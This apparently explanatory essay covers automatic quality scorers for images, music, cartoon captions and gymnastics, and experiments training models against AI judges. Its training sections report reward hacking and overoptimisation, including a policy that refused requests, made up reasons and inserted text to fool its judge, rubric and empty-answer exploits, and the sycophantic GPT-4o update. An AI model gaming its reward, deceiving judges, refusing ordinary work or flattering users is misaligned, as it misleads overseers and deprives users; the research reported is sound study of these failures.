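| Genre or style | Works | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 47% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 40% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 39% |
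| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 9% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

The medians differ by only about a point, but developers often keep only pictures that score at least 6.5. In LAION's own collection, about one picture in 1,900 scores that high, so a modest difference in average score can exclude almost all pictures in a style. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who specialised in French street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or more. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí.

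This shows that a high score can't replace a critic's verdict, and that a developer who filters by the score will keep few abstract pictures. The predictor may still be accurate, because it is meant to predict how people answer the question "How much do you like this image?", and many people might well prefer a Cortès to a Picasso.

The researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, all of them by Western or Japanese artists. None of the 6,191 images from the department covering Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached even 6. Taylor and colleagues see this as a Western bias, but acknowledge that the predictor may just give higher scores to flat, figurative pictures. That seems to account for much of the difference, since the department's median was 4.71, compared with 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts and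 4.29, the lowest of all, for Greek and Roman art. Many of these images are photographs of objects, so the comparison can't show whether the predictor is biased against a culture or against photographs of pots and statues. Either way, filtering a training set by these scores would remove most African art.

### Scores learned from choices between pictures

Newer scorers learn from comparisons instead of ratings. Ma, Shui and colleagues collected 1.17 million comparisons between pictures for the same request for *HPSv3* (2025). They replaced CLIP with a larger model that processes the request and the picture together. A small model on top produces a score and a measure of its uncertainty, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula. In the standard formula, a gap of 1 between two scores means the higher-scoring picture has a 73% chance of being preferred. If each score also has an uncertainty (standard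 deviation) of 1, the chance falls to about 68%. The model can therefore avoid confident predictions on difficult pairs.

To select annotators, Ma and colleagues first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. They report that the artists' verdicts converged 80% of the time. Prospective annotators had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. This test is strict enough that a typical artist would fail it about 37% of the time, if she matches the panel's verdict 80% of the time. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, considering the images' beauty, coherence and fit to the request. For training, the researchers kept only the pairs on which confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95%. They also added choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made for themselves.

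Discarding contested pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes most of the evidence about works that divide people. If the pattern in AVA holds here, many of those works are unconventional. Older scorers may also have influenced the new one. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to find good photographs for comparison with AI images, keeping the top 10% in each category. If that predictor favoured the same kinds of pictures as LAION's, the human annotators never saw the kinds of photographs that both rated poorly.

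HPSv3 scored the preferred picture higher in 76.9% of pairs from its own test set. On a test set of individual users' choices, collected for an earlier scorer called PickScore, it matched the user's choice 72.8% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be due to users choosing inconsistently.

*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) compares HPSv3's predecessor with individual viewers in two tests. One used pictures from a single family of image generators, and the other used pictures from a much wider range of sources.

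| Predictor of a viewer's choice | One family of generators | Wide range of sources |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (match between picture and request) | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| LAION predictor | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| Another viewer | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 83.3% |

The LAION predictor did almost as well as another person on the wide range of pictures, even though it isn't given the request. It did little better than guessing on pictures from one model family, and AI judges of text had the same weakness. The first column is probably the better guide to performance in training, because all the pictures in a group come from one model during training.

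A scorer that predicts average taste could match one viewer's choices on the wide range of pictures at most about 87% of the time, according to the formula for the agreement ceiling. HPS v2 came close to this limit, so doing much better would require information about the individual viewer.

### Music scores

In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe a comparable scorer they built for sound. They argue that a single rating for overall quality mixes up different things, so they asked for four separate ratings. Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity and distortion. Production complexity is the number of components in the sound. Content enjoyment covers emotional impact and artistic skill, and content usefulness is how useful the recording would be for making new material.

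Tjandra and colleagues recruited 158 raters from the general public. The raters had to agree closely with experts on quality and complexity, but were not required to agree on enjoyment. They rated about 97,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds, with three ratings per clip, and the researchers trained the scorer to predict these ratings from the sound alone. To test it on music, they used 1,000 clips of ordinary recorded music and a separate set of 500 clips, 400 of which AI systems had generated. Ten listeners with audio training rated each clip. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and the scorer's.

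| Quality | Recorded music | Mostly AI-made music |
|---|---|---|
| Production quality | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Production complexity | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Enjoyment | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Usefulness | 0.84 | 0.56 |

With recorded music, the scorer predicted technical qualities better than enjoyment. But a separate Audiobox model, trained only to predict production quality, had a correlation of 0.66 with listeners' enjoyment. Much of the enjoyment score may therefore reflect whether a recording sounds clean and professional. With AI-made music, the scorer predicted enjoyment better than production quality. The researchers suggest that the lower figures are due to the lack of AI-made sound in the training data. A generator's technical faults may also differ from the hiss and distortion of a poor recording.

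The scorer can't measure how a song develops, because it analyses ten seconds at a time and averages the results. It can't detect, for example, that a final chorus resolves something from the opening verse. It also reduces each recording to a single channel, although its raters' instructions for production quality included the placement of sounds in stereo.

*SongEval* (2025) addresses the first of these limits by using complete songs, rated for coherence, memorability, clarity of structure, naturalness of vocal breathing and phrasing, and overall musicality. Models trained on these ratings predicted human judgements better than existing measures did. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) reports that the collection has 2,399 songs, most of them AI-generated, rated by 16 experts. That paper therefore also used 1,569 Chinese songs,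 most of them human-made, rated by four music experts.

A scorer trained on songs from a few generators might learn to recognise their typical sound instead of good music. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) tested for this by adding songs from six systems not represented in the regular test set. It also included songs with one quality deliberately damaged, such as a memorable song that lacks coherence. A scorer that has only learned a general impression of quality would tend to rate such a song high or low on every quality.

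### Cartoon captions

Research on humour often uses the *New Yorker* Cartoon Caption Contest, in which the magazine publishes a cartoon and readers submit thousands of captions. Other readers rate the captions as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. Researchers can test an automatic score against these ratings or against the judgement of editors and experienced caption writers.

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) compared AI models with people on several tasks. An expert caption writer scored perfectly on two tasks that used the contest's finalists, matching captions to cartoons and ranking captions. But the same expert agreed with the crowd on only 60% of pairs when the captions were ranked 10th and 1,000th, and on 40% when they were ranked 30th and 300th. The researchers attribute this to experts valuing originality and craft while crowds favour jokes that are easy to get.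 Both figures come from one person, and if the test used fewer than about 100 pairs, neither would be clearly different from guessing. Non-experts did substantially worse than the expert on every task.

The AI models in that study included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025. Both OpenAI models were among the strongest, and o3 was the most accurate at matching captions to cartoons. DeepSeek-R1 also did well on matching and ranking, but it worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, which people had checked. The researchers suggest that o3 may know more *New Yorker* material than open models do. Matching captions to cartoons also tests understanding, and someone can see why a joke fits without finding it funny.

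*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports a different result for experts. Five well-known figures from the contest's world judged pairs of captions from 50 contests, with some pairs matching a top-ranked caption against the 1,000th. They agreed strongly with each other. Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest, agreed with the crowd's ranking most often, slightly more often than an AI model the researchers trained on the task. A model that matches experts on this test has therefore learned to predict popularity about as well as they can. If experts and the crowd diverge as much as the 2026 study suggests, such a model would often reject the captions an editor prefers.

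Large differences in popularity also make the problem look easier than it is. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, chose the more popular caption in about 70% of pairs. Its harder version of the task mixes one of the ten best captions with ten from around 1,000th place. Under the selection formula's bell-curve assumption, a judge that is right on 70% of pairs would find the best of these eleven captions only about a quarter of the time.

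### Gymnastics

Artistic gymnastics has a rulebook, the Code of Points, so a program can check part of a performance without predicting anyone's taste. *Judging the judges* explains that the difficulty score adds up the listed values of a routine's hardest moves, while the execution score starts at 10 and falls with each fault, such as a bent leg. Each vault has a single difficulty value.

World Gymnastics, the sport's international federation, and the Japanese company Fujitsu have been developing a Judging Support System (JSS) since 2017. According to OA Sport's *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS* (2026), four cameras film the gymnast, and software finds the joints in each image and connects them into a digital skeleton. The software then measures features such as the angle of the hips and knees, the arch of the trunk and the width of a split, and compares them with the Code of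 Points. World Gymnastics explains that the system recognises each element, such as a leap or a somersault, as a combination of simpler movements.

Officials use these measurements to decide which element a gymnast performed, and so what it is worth. According to World Gymnastics' *Element Recognition Criteria*, the world championships have used the system when a gymnast's team challenges a score or when officials hold one back for review. The system makes no official decisions, according to World Gymnastics' *Judging Support System (JSS)*. For the October 2026 championships in Rotterdam, the federation planned to give the system to the supervisors of all ten events.

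At Rotterdam, the Canadian gymnast Ellie Black intended to vault in a layout position, in which the body stays straight, but the judges classified her vault as a pike, in which the hips bend. EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal* reports that she lost 0.6 points as a result. Black said that judges were using the system to measure hip angles, and that a similar vault had counted as a layout at the 2024 Olympics. She argued that a slight bend should lose marks for execution but not change which vault is credited. She was objecting to the rule, which would set a sharp boundary between the two positions however accurate the camera was. Bermudez's *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics* describes similar complaints from Carlos Yulo and Harry Hepworth, two finalists in the men's event, after they lost 0.4 points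 on the same vault.

Small measurement errors also matter near a boundary. EssentiallySports' *World Gymnastics President Makes Alarming AI Statement* mentions a study of split leaps by nine college gymnasts, in which the system measured the largest split angles as 1.1 degrees wider, on average, than laboratory equipment did. That is a good result for cameras in a sports hall, but an error of that size could change the verdict on a leap that falls just short of the required angle.

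Judges still decide the marks for artistry. The floor rules in BUCS's *BG WTC FLOOR help sheet 2025 2028 July 2024* (2024) assign these deductions to the execution panel. Some of the listed faults, such as feet that aren't pointed or movements that are too small, involve positions that cameras might one day measure. A program could also check whether the routine ends on the beat. "Poor expressive engagement" with the style of the music would be much harder to define. Morinari Watanabe, the federation's president, has said he dreams of having computers award all the scores, but the present system does not score artistry.

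### Do the weak spots match?

The results for pictures and captions are the most alike. In both, the scorers predict popular choices fairly well when the options differ a lot, but they do worse on small differences, and an expert may not share the popular taste. Music fits this pattern less well. Enjoyment was the hardest quality to predict for recorded music, but for AI-made music it was easier to predict than technical quality. Gymnastics provides no evidence on whether a program could match judges' marks for artistry, because the federation's system doesn't score artistry.

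In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a more systematic comparison, though only for texts. They gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including jokes, stories, news and computer code, and used three kinds of model to predict the judgements. The first used only measurements a program can make. The second added criteria written in words and scored by an AI judge. The third also learned directly from the texts and the judgements, as a reward model does.

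In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Humour stood out because programs could measure relatively little of it, but written criteria captured a good deal. The researchers remark that jokes can apparently be explained in words. A rubric might therefore work better for jokes than for stories, where the written criteria captured less of the preference.

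The missing part also tended to be larger when more people judged, and was largest for community votes. Expert selections were easier to put into words. This is some reason to think that a rubric could follow an editor's taste more closely than a crowd's, even though crowds supply far more data. Spangher and colleagues caution that their gaps don't prove that people have knowledge they can't express. Their method estimates the value of criteria that nobody has found yet, and a better search might still find some of them.

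## Training experiments: what models learn when an automatic judge sets the reward

Every test of a judge described so far used works that already existed, but in training the policy keeps producing new ones. Suppose a judge is right about nearly all of a model's drafts of the sisters' story, but wildly overrates the 2% that end with a letter from the dead father. This judge would do very well on a fixed test. Under GRPO, about 15% of groups of eight drafts contain such an ending, and in each of those groups the algorithm makes the letter more likely. More groups then contain it, until most drafts end with the letter and the same judge is wrong about most of what it grades.

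### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of over-optimisation. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and called that model the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its gold-standard score.

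They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the new policy, this takes the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become, and it averages the result over many outputs. A KL divergence of 0 means nothing has changed. At 2, the new policy's outputs are typically about seven times as probable as they were under the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold-standard score:

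best of n drafts: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the small model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model.

For the best of n drafts, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the gain from the number of drafts. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, with quality measured in standard deviations above the starting model, choosing the best of 16 drafts gives a d of about 1.35 and a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes about 150 drafts, and then falls. With 22,000 drafts it is 0.75, about the same as with six, and with 24 million it would be back to zero. The small reward model's score rises throughout.

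In the second formula, the loss grows with ln d instead of d, so the rise and the fall are both more gradual. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than selection did for the same gain, so we can't use KL divergence to tell which method has optimised harder.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and didn't derive them from a theory. But they settled on the first formula using at most 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The fall in quality also rules out the benign case of independent, normally distributed errors.

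Larger reward models and more labels raised the quality that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Using four times as many labels helped, but going over the same labels four times didn't. The researchers tried subtracting a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. The penalty slowed this movement but didn't improve the gold-standard score at any given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

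*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. The formula also fitted well there, with GPT-4 judging quality, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly took the reward model as given and did not examine how far a particular amount of preference data justifies moving the policy.

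### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, repeats this design with recent models. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and smaller judges from the Qwen3 family learned from about 164,000 of these scored answers.

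The non-reasoning judges (up to 14 billion parameters) gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges (up to 8 billion) wrote an analysis first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold standard's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the gold standard's. They then used the judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold standard graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

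Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. With a larger judge, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but every policy still ended with a poor gold-standard score, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast.

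The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on a fixed test (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and what happened in training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Did gold-standard scores hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
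| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict the training outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with almost identical agreement had opposite results. Copying the gold standard's reasoning seems to have mattered, and judges that had learned from shorter reasoning produced weaker policies.

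But the rising scores didn't reflect better answers. The researchers read more than 100 answers by the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same deception throughout. The policy refused the user's request, made up reasons for refusing, and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as an excellent answer. The judge's instructions already prohibited such tricks, and adding more rules didn't help.

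The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this small policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 91% using related tactics. The two Qwen policies scored much lower, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

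A likely explanation is that a judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning also copies its weaknesses. When a policy exploits a flaw that only the small judge has, its gold-standard score falls and the developer can see the drop, but when both judges share the flaw, both scores rise. The gold standard was itself an AI, so the researchers couldn't see the problem in the scores and found it by reading the answers.

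### Experiments that improved writing

Other experiments ended with people judging the writing, and their results are better. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models using 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that experienced writers had edited to remove clichés, needless explanation and similar faults. Each original and its edited version form a preference pair, because the writer presumably thought the edited version was better. The writers had also scored both versions out of 10. An edit can teach a model more than a choice between two poor drafts, which shows only which one is less bad.

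The Writing Quality Benchmark, built to test the reward models, has 4,729 comparisons from five collections. Experts judged the comparisons in four collections, and visitors to Chatbot Arena judged those in the fifth. The table shows accuracy on four collections and the average over all five.

| Judge | Human or AI text | AI draft or expert edit | Two human texts | Crowd votes | Average of five |
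|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram (a detector of AI text) | 100% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

The average of 74.3% overstates how well the reward model judges quality. The human text always wins in the first column, so a program that only detects AI text would get every pair there right. GPT-4o preferred the AI text in more than nine out of ten of those pairs. Without them, the reward model averages about 68% and o3 about 63%. The reward model's clearest advantage is on expert edits, the kind of judgement it was trained on. It did no better than chance on the crowd's votes, which fits the earlier evidence that experts and ordinary readers judge by different standards.

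The researchers then trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit drafts as the experts did. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and had the reward model choose the best one. Nine professional writers ranked the chosen edit against the first draft and a randomly selected edit. The chosen edit had an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, so most of the improvement came from the reward model's selection.

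An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points. However, choosing among 20 edits is mild optimisation, on the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't use the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where much stronger optimisation would have been more likely to exploit its flaws.

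For *Rewarding Creativity*, researchers at Alibaba collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair, and kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdicts matched the screenwriter's regardless of which story came first. They trained a reward model on these to write its own analyses. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several leading models agreed.

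The largest version matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a standard Bradley-Terry model of the same size. In LitBench, writing out reasoning made a reward model worse, so the benefit may depend on how carefully developers select the reasoning the model learns from.

The researchers used this reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer with GRPO. For each request, they chose one draft at random as a reference. Every other draft earned +1 if the reward model picked it over the reference and −1 if not. Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new requests. They preferred the trained model to the version before this training in 72.4% of comparisons, preferred the earlier version in 17.5%, and called the rest ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons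 and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% against a version trained the same way but with the Bradley-Terry reward.

This is good evidence that training with an imperfect judge can teach a model to write stories people like better. The paper describes the screenwriters who labelled the reward data but not the expertise of the final annotators, so it is less clear what kind of people prefer these stories. If the annotators were general readers, the result may reflect a taste for clear, smooth prose. The requests also included character profiles, earlier events and an outline, so the model had to follow a plot more than invent one.

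*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) replaced human preferences with a theory of narrative. The critic Tzvetan Todorov described stories as moving through five stages: an equilibrium, a disruption, recognition of the disruption, an attempt to deal with it, and a new equilibrium. The task was to rewrite the end of a very short story after one event had changed. Each ending was scored on whether it was logical, whether it was causally coherent and whether it kept the stages of the original, and its overall score was the lowest of the three. A separate "narrativity" score was the number of different kinds of stage in a text.

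Two small AI judges, Selene and M-Prometheus, supplied the rewards. Gemini 3 Flash graded the final texts, and nobody checked those grades against human verdicts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, and its last column shows how much the wording overlaps with the nearest human-written ending.

| Version | Overall (1–3) | Narrativity (1–5) | Overlap with human wording (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
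| Before training | 2.08 | 4.35 | 0.34 |
| Trained to imitate human endings | 2.26 | 4.69 | 0.81 |
| Rewarded for overall score by Selene | 1.76 | 4.49 | 0.17 |
| Rewarded for overall score by M-Prometheus | 2.40 | 4.53 | 0.18 |
| Rewarded for narrativity by Selene | 2.55 | 4.73 | 0.09 |
| Human writers | 2.81 | 4.72 | 1.00 |

Rewarding narrativity gave the best overall score of any trained version, and it did the same for the Qwen and Olmo policies. This supports the idea that a simple theory of structure can be a useful reward. The Qwen and Olmo policies scored about 4.9 on narrativity, higher than the human writers, but their overall scores stayed well below the human ones, so a developer who tracked only narrativity would have wrongly concluded that the models had overtaken people.

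Training Llama on Selene's reward for overall quality made it worse, although Selene had agreed slightly better with the human annotators than M-Prometheus had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the most accurate judge doesn't necessarily provide the best reward for training. The gains are less certain than the human results at Alibaba, because Gemini's overall grades had agreed only modestly with two human annotators on an earlier sample.

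### Rubrics as rewards

Todorov's criteria are a short rubric. Developers often write longer ones, hoping that definite criteria will make a judge harder to fool, and on fixed tests they do. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 examples chosen to mislead them with length, formatting or tone. Rubrics raised every judge's average accuracy, with gpt-oss-120b rising from 50% to 84%.

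Rubric scores are less reliable when a model is trained to raise them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Three leading models then applied the same rubrics as a check. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three models rejected.

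With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it had to state, or was on the right topic but made a different point. Judges would be prone to the same mistakes when using a story rubric. If a criterion asks for an ending that grows out of earlier events and changes how the sisters see their father, a judge might give full marks to an ending that does only one of these.

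*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a cruder failure called vacuous credit, in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic advice containing none of the required content.

However, a better judge can't fix a bad rubric. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but models of the same class preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

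Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and under 9% to faults it should avoid, so a policy could gain marks by adding material. They present this link as a correlation and haven't tested it by changing the weights. All the judges were AIs, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. Still, AI judges' usual bias towards long answers can't explain why they preferred the untrained policy, whose answers were shorter.

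The imbalance is probably worse in art. A rubric's author can list features a good story might have, such as sensory detail or a distinctive voice, but a story with all of them can still be overwritten, sentimental or dull, and nobody can list every way a story can fail. What a writer leaves out may also matter as much as what they include, and a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion would give restrained writing a lower score.

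Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability closely tracked the three leading models' scores and peaked at about the same time, whereas the weak training judge's reward kept rising. The method needs no outside judge, but it shows only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

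### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

Training doesn't exploit every flaw in a judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. They multiply these two rates and call the product exposure. If a policy produces 256 answers per training step, 2% of them use a trick, and the judge rewards that trick 60% of the time, then the trick earns a reward about three times per step.

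They tested this on mathematics problems, where a program could check the true answer. Some AI judges accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or a phrase that introduces reasoning without supplying any. The researchers first taught a small policy to produce 14 such patterns at different rates, then trained it against seven judges in 36 main runs. In 12 runs, the policy began exploiting a flaw in the judge, and it always exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

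As in the Meta and Yale experiment, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because of how GRPO compares answers within a group. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage over the group average is about 2.5 standard deviations. If six earn a reward, the advantage of each is about 0.5. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only answer that earns a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly.

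Without seeding, the patterns were so rare that no exploitation began within 300 steps. The method therefore predicts the order in which a policy will find flaws that its outputs already sometimes trigger, and nobody has tested it on creative work. If it carries over, a policy might not start with the literary nonsense that OpenAI's models rated so highly, because an ordinary policy hardly ever writes it. Something the policy already does often, such as adding ornate similes or a tidy consoling ending, would have much higher exposure. But Lyu and colleagues also saw the first pattern later displaced by one that the judge accepted more readily, so a policy that began with ornate similes could conceivably move on to nonsense.

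Measuring exposure for stories would take more work. The production rate is easy to find by sampling drafts, but people would have to read them to determine how often the judge overrates them.

### Loss of variety

Training can also narrow what a model writes even when the reward model has no flaw to exploit. Suppose a model writes plain and ornate stories equally often, and 60% of readers prefer the plain ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model that has learned this preference perfectly scores plain stories 0.405 higher. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each story a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. If β is 1, the model writes plain stories 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, and with no penalty it writes only plain stories. Gao and colleagues' main experiments, the Meta and Yale experiments,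 and Lyu and colleagues' runs all used no penalty.

Similarly, training an image generator to raise its LAION score would strongly push it to stop producing abstract paintings, even if a substantial minority of viewers liked them best.

Overlap with human wording measures how closely a model's endings match human ones, not how much they vary from story to story. Liu and colleagues cite low overlap as evidence that reinforcement learning made their stories more diverse. Llama's overlap fell from 0.34 to 0.09 under the narrativity reward, and Qwen's from 0.57 to 0.003. But a model that gave every story the same peculiar ending would also have a very low overlap. Overlap was high after imitation training because those models often repeated the original ending word for word.

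A better measure compares a model's outputs with one another. The Vendi score, which Yu and colleagues use, estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. It is 1 if all the items are the same and equals the number of items if they have nothing in common. When the researchers asked leading models to invent 1,000 tasks without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while a pool of 175 example tasks scored 20.0. Prompting with the whole pool raised the score of the generated tasks to 29.1, so the models could produce more varied tasks than they did by default.

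These scores came from finished models inventing tasks, so they can't show how much variety any particular stage of training removed. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare the Vendi scores of many stories written for the same request before and after that stage. Readers would also have to judge the stories, because a model can raise its score by writing varied nonsense.

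## Records from deployed systems and published work

Entries in a behaviour log record different things. A click means a title or first line made someone want to see more. An upvote means someone who had probably read at least part of a story chose to raise its public score. A thumbs-up means a chatbot's reply pleased a user enough, at that moment, to press a button. How well any of these reflects quality depends on who responds, how soon they respond, and what besides quality pleased them.

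Most readers never vote, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose 10,000 people read each of two stories, and 5% of delighted readers upvote, 0.5% of mildly pleased readers upvote, and 1% of disappointed readers downvote. A quiet story delights 1,000 people, mildly pleases 8,000 and disappoints 1,000, so it gets 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes. A showier story delights 3,000, mildly pleases 2,000 and disappoints 5,000, so it gets 160 upvotes and 50 downvotes. The showy story wins by 110 net votes to 80, although it disappointed half its readers. Ranking by the percentage of positive votes would put the quiet story first, by 90% to 76%, so the developer's choice of formula decides which story the model learns from.

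The timing of feedback matters because readers click before reading and usually give a thumbs-up right after, like the quick ratings in the kitsch study. Vote totals also depend on when a story was posted, so LitBench had to correct its Reddit data for posting order.

A user may also press the button for reasons unrelated to the writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story based on their own idea may give a thumbs-up because they are pleased to see the idea written out. Someone who shows the chatbot the sisters' story and asks for an opinion may do so because it praised them.

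### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this problem is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

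OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

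Changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores an honest reply to a would-be novelist at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a signal based on user feedback scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second new signal with the same scores takes another 20%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

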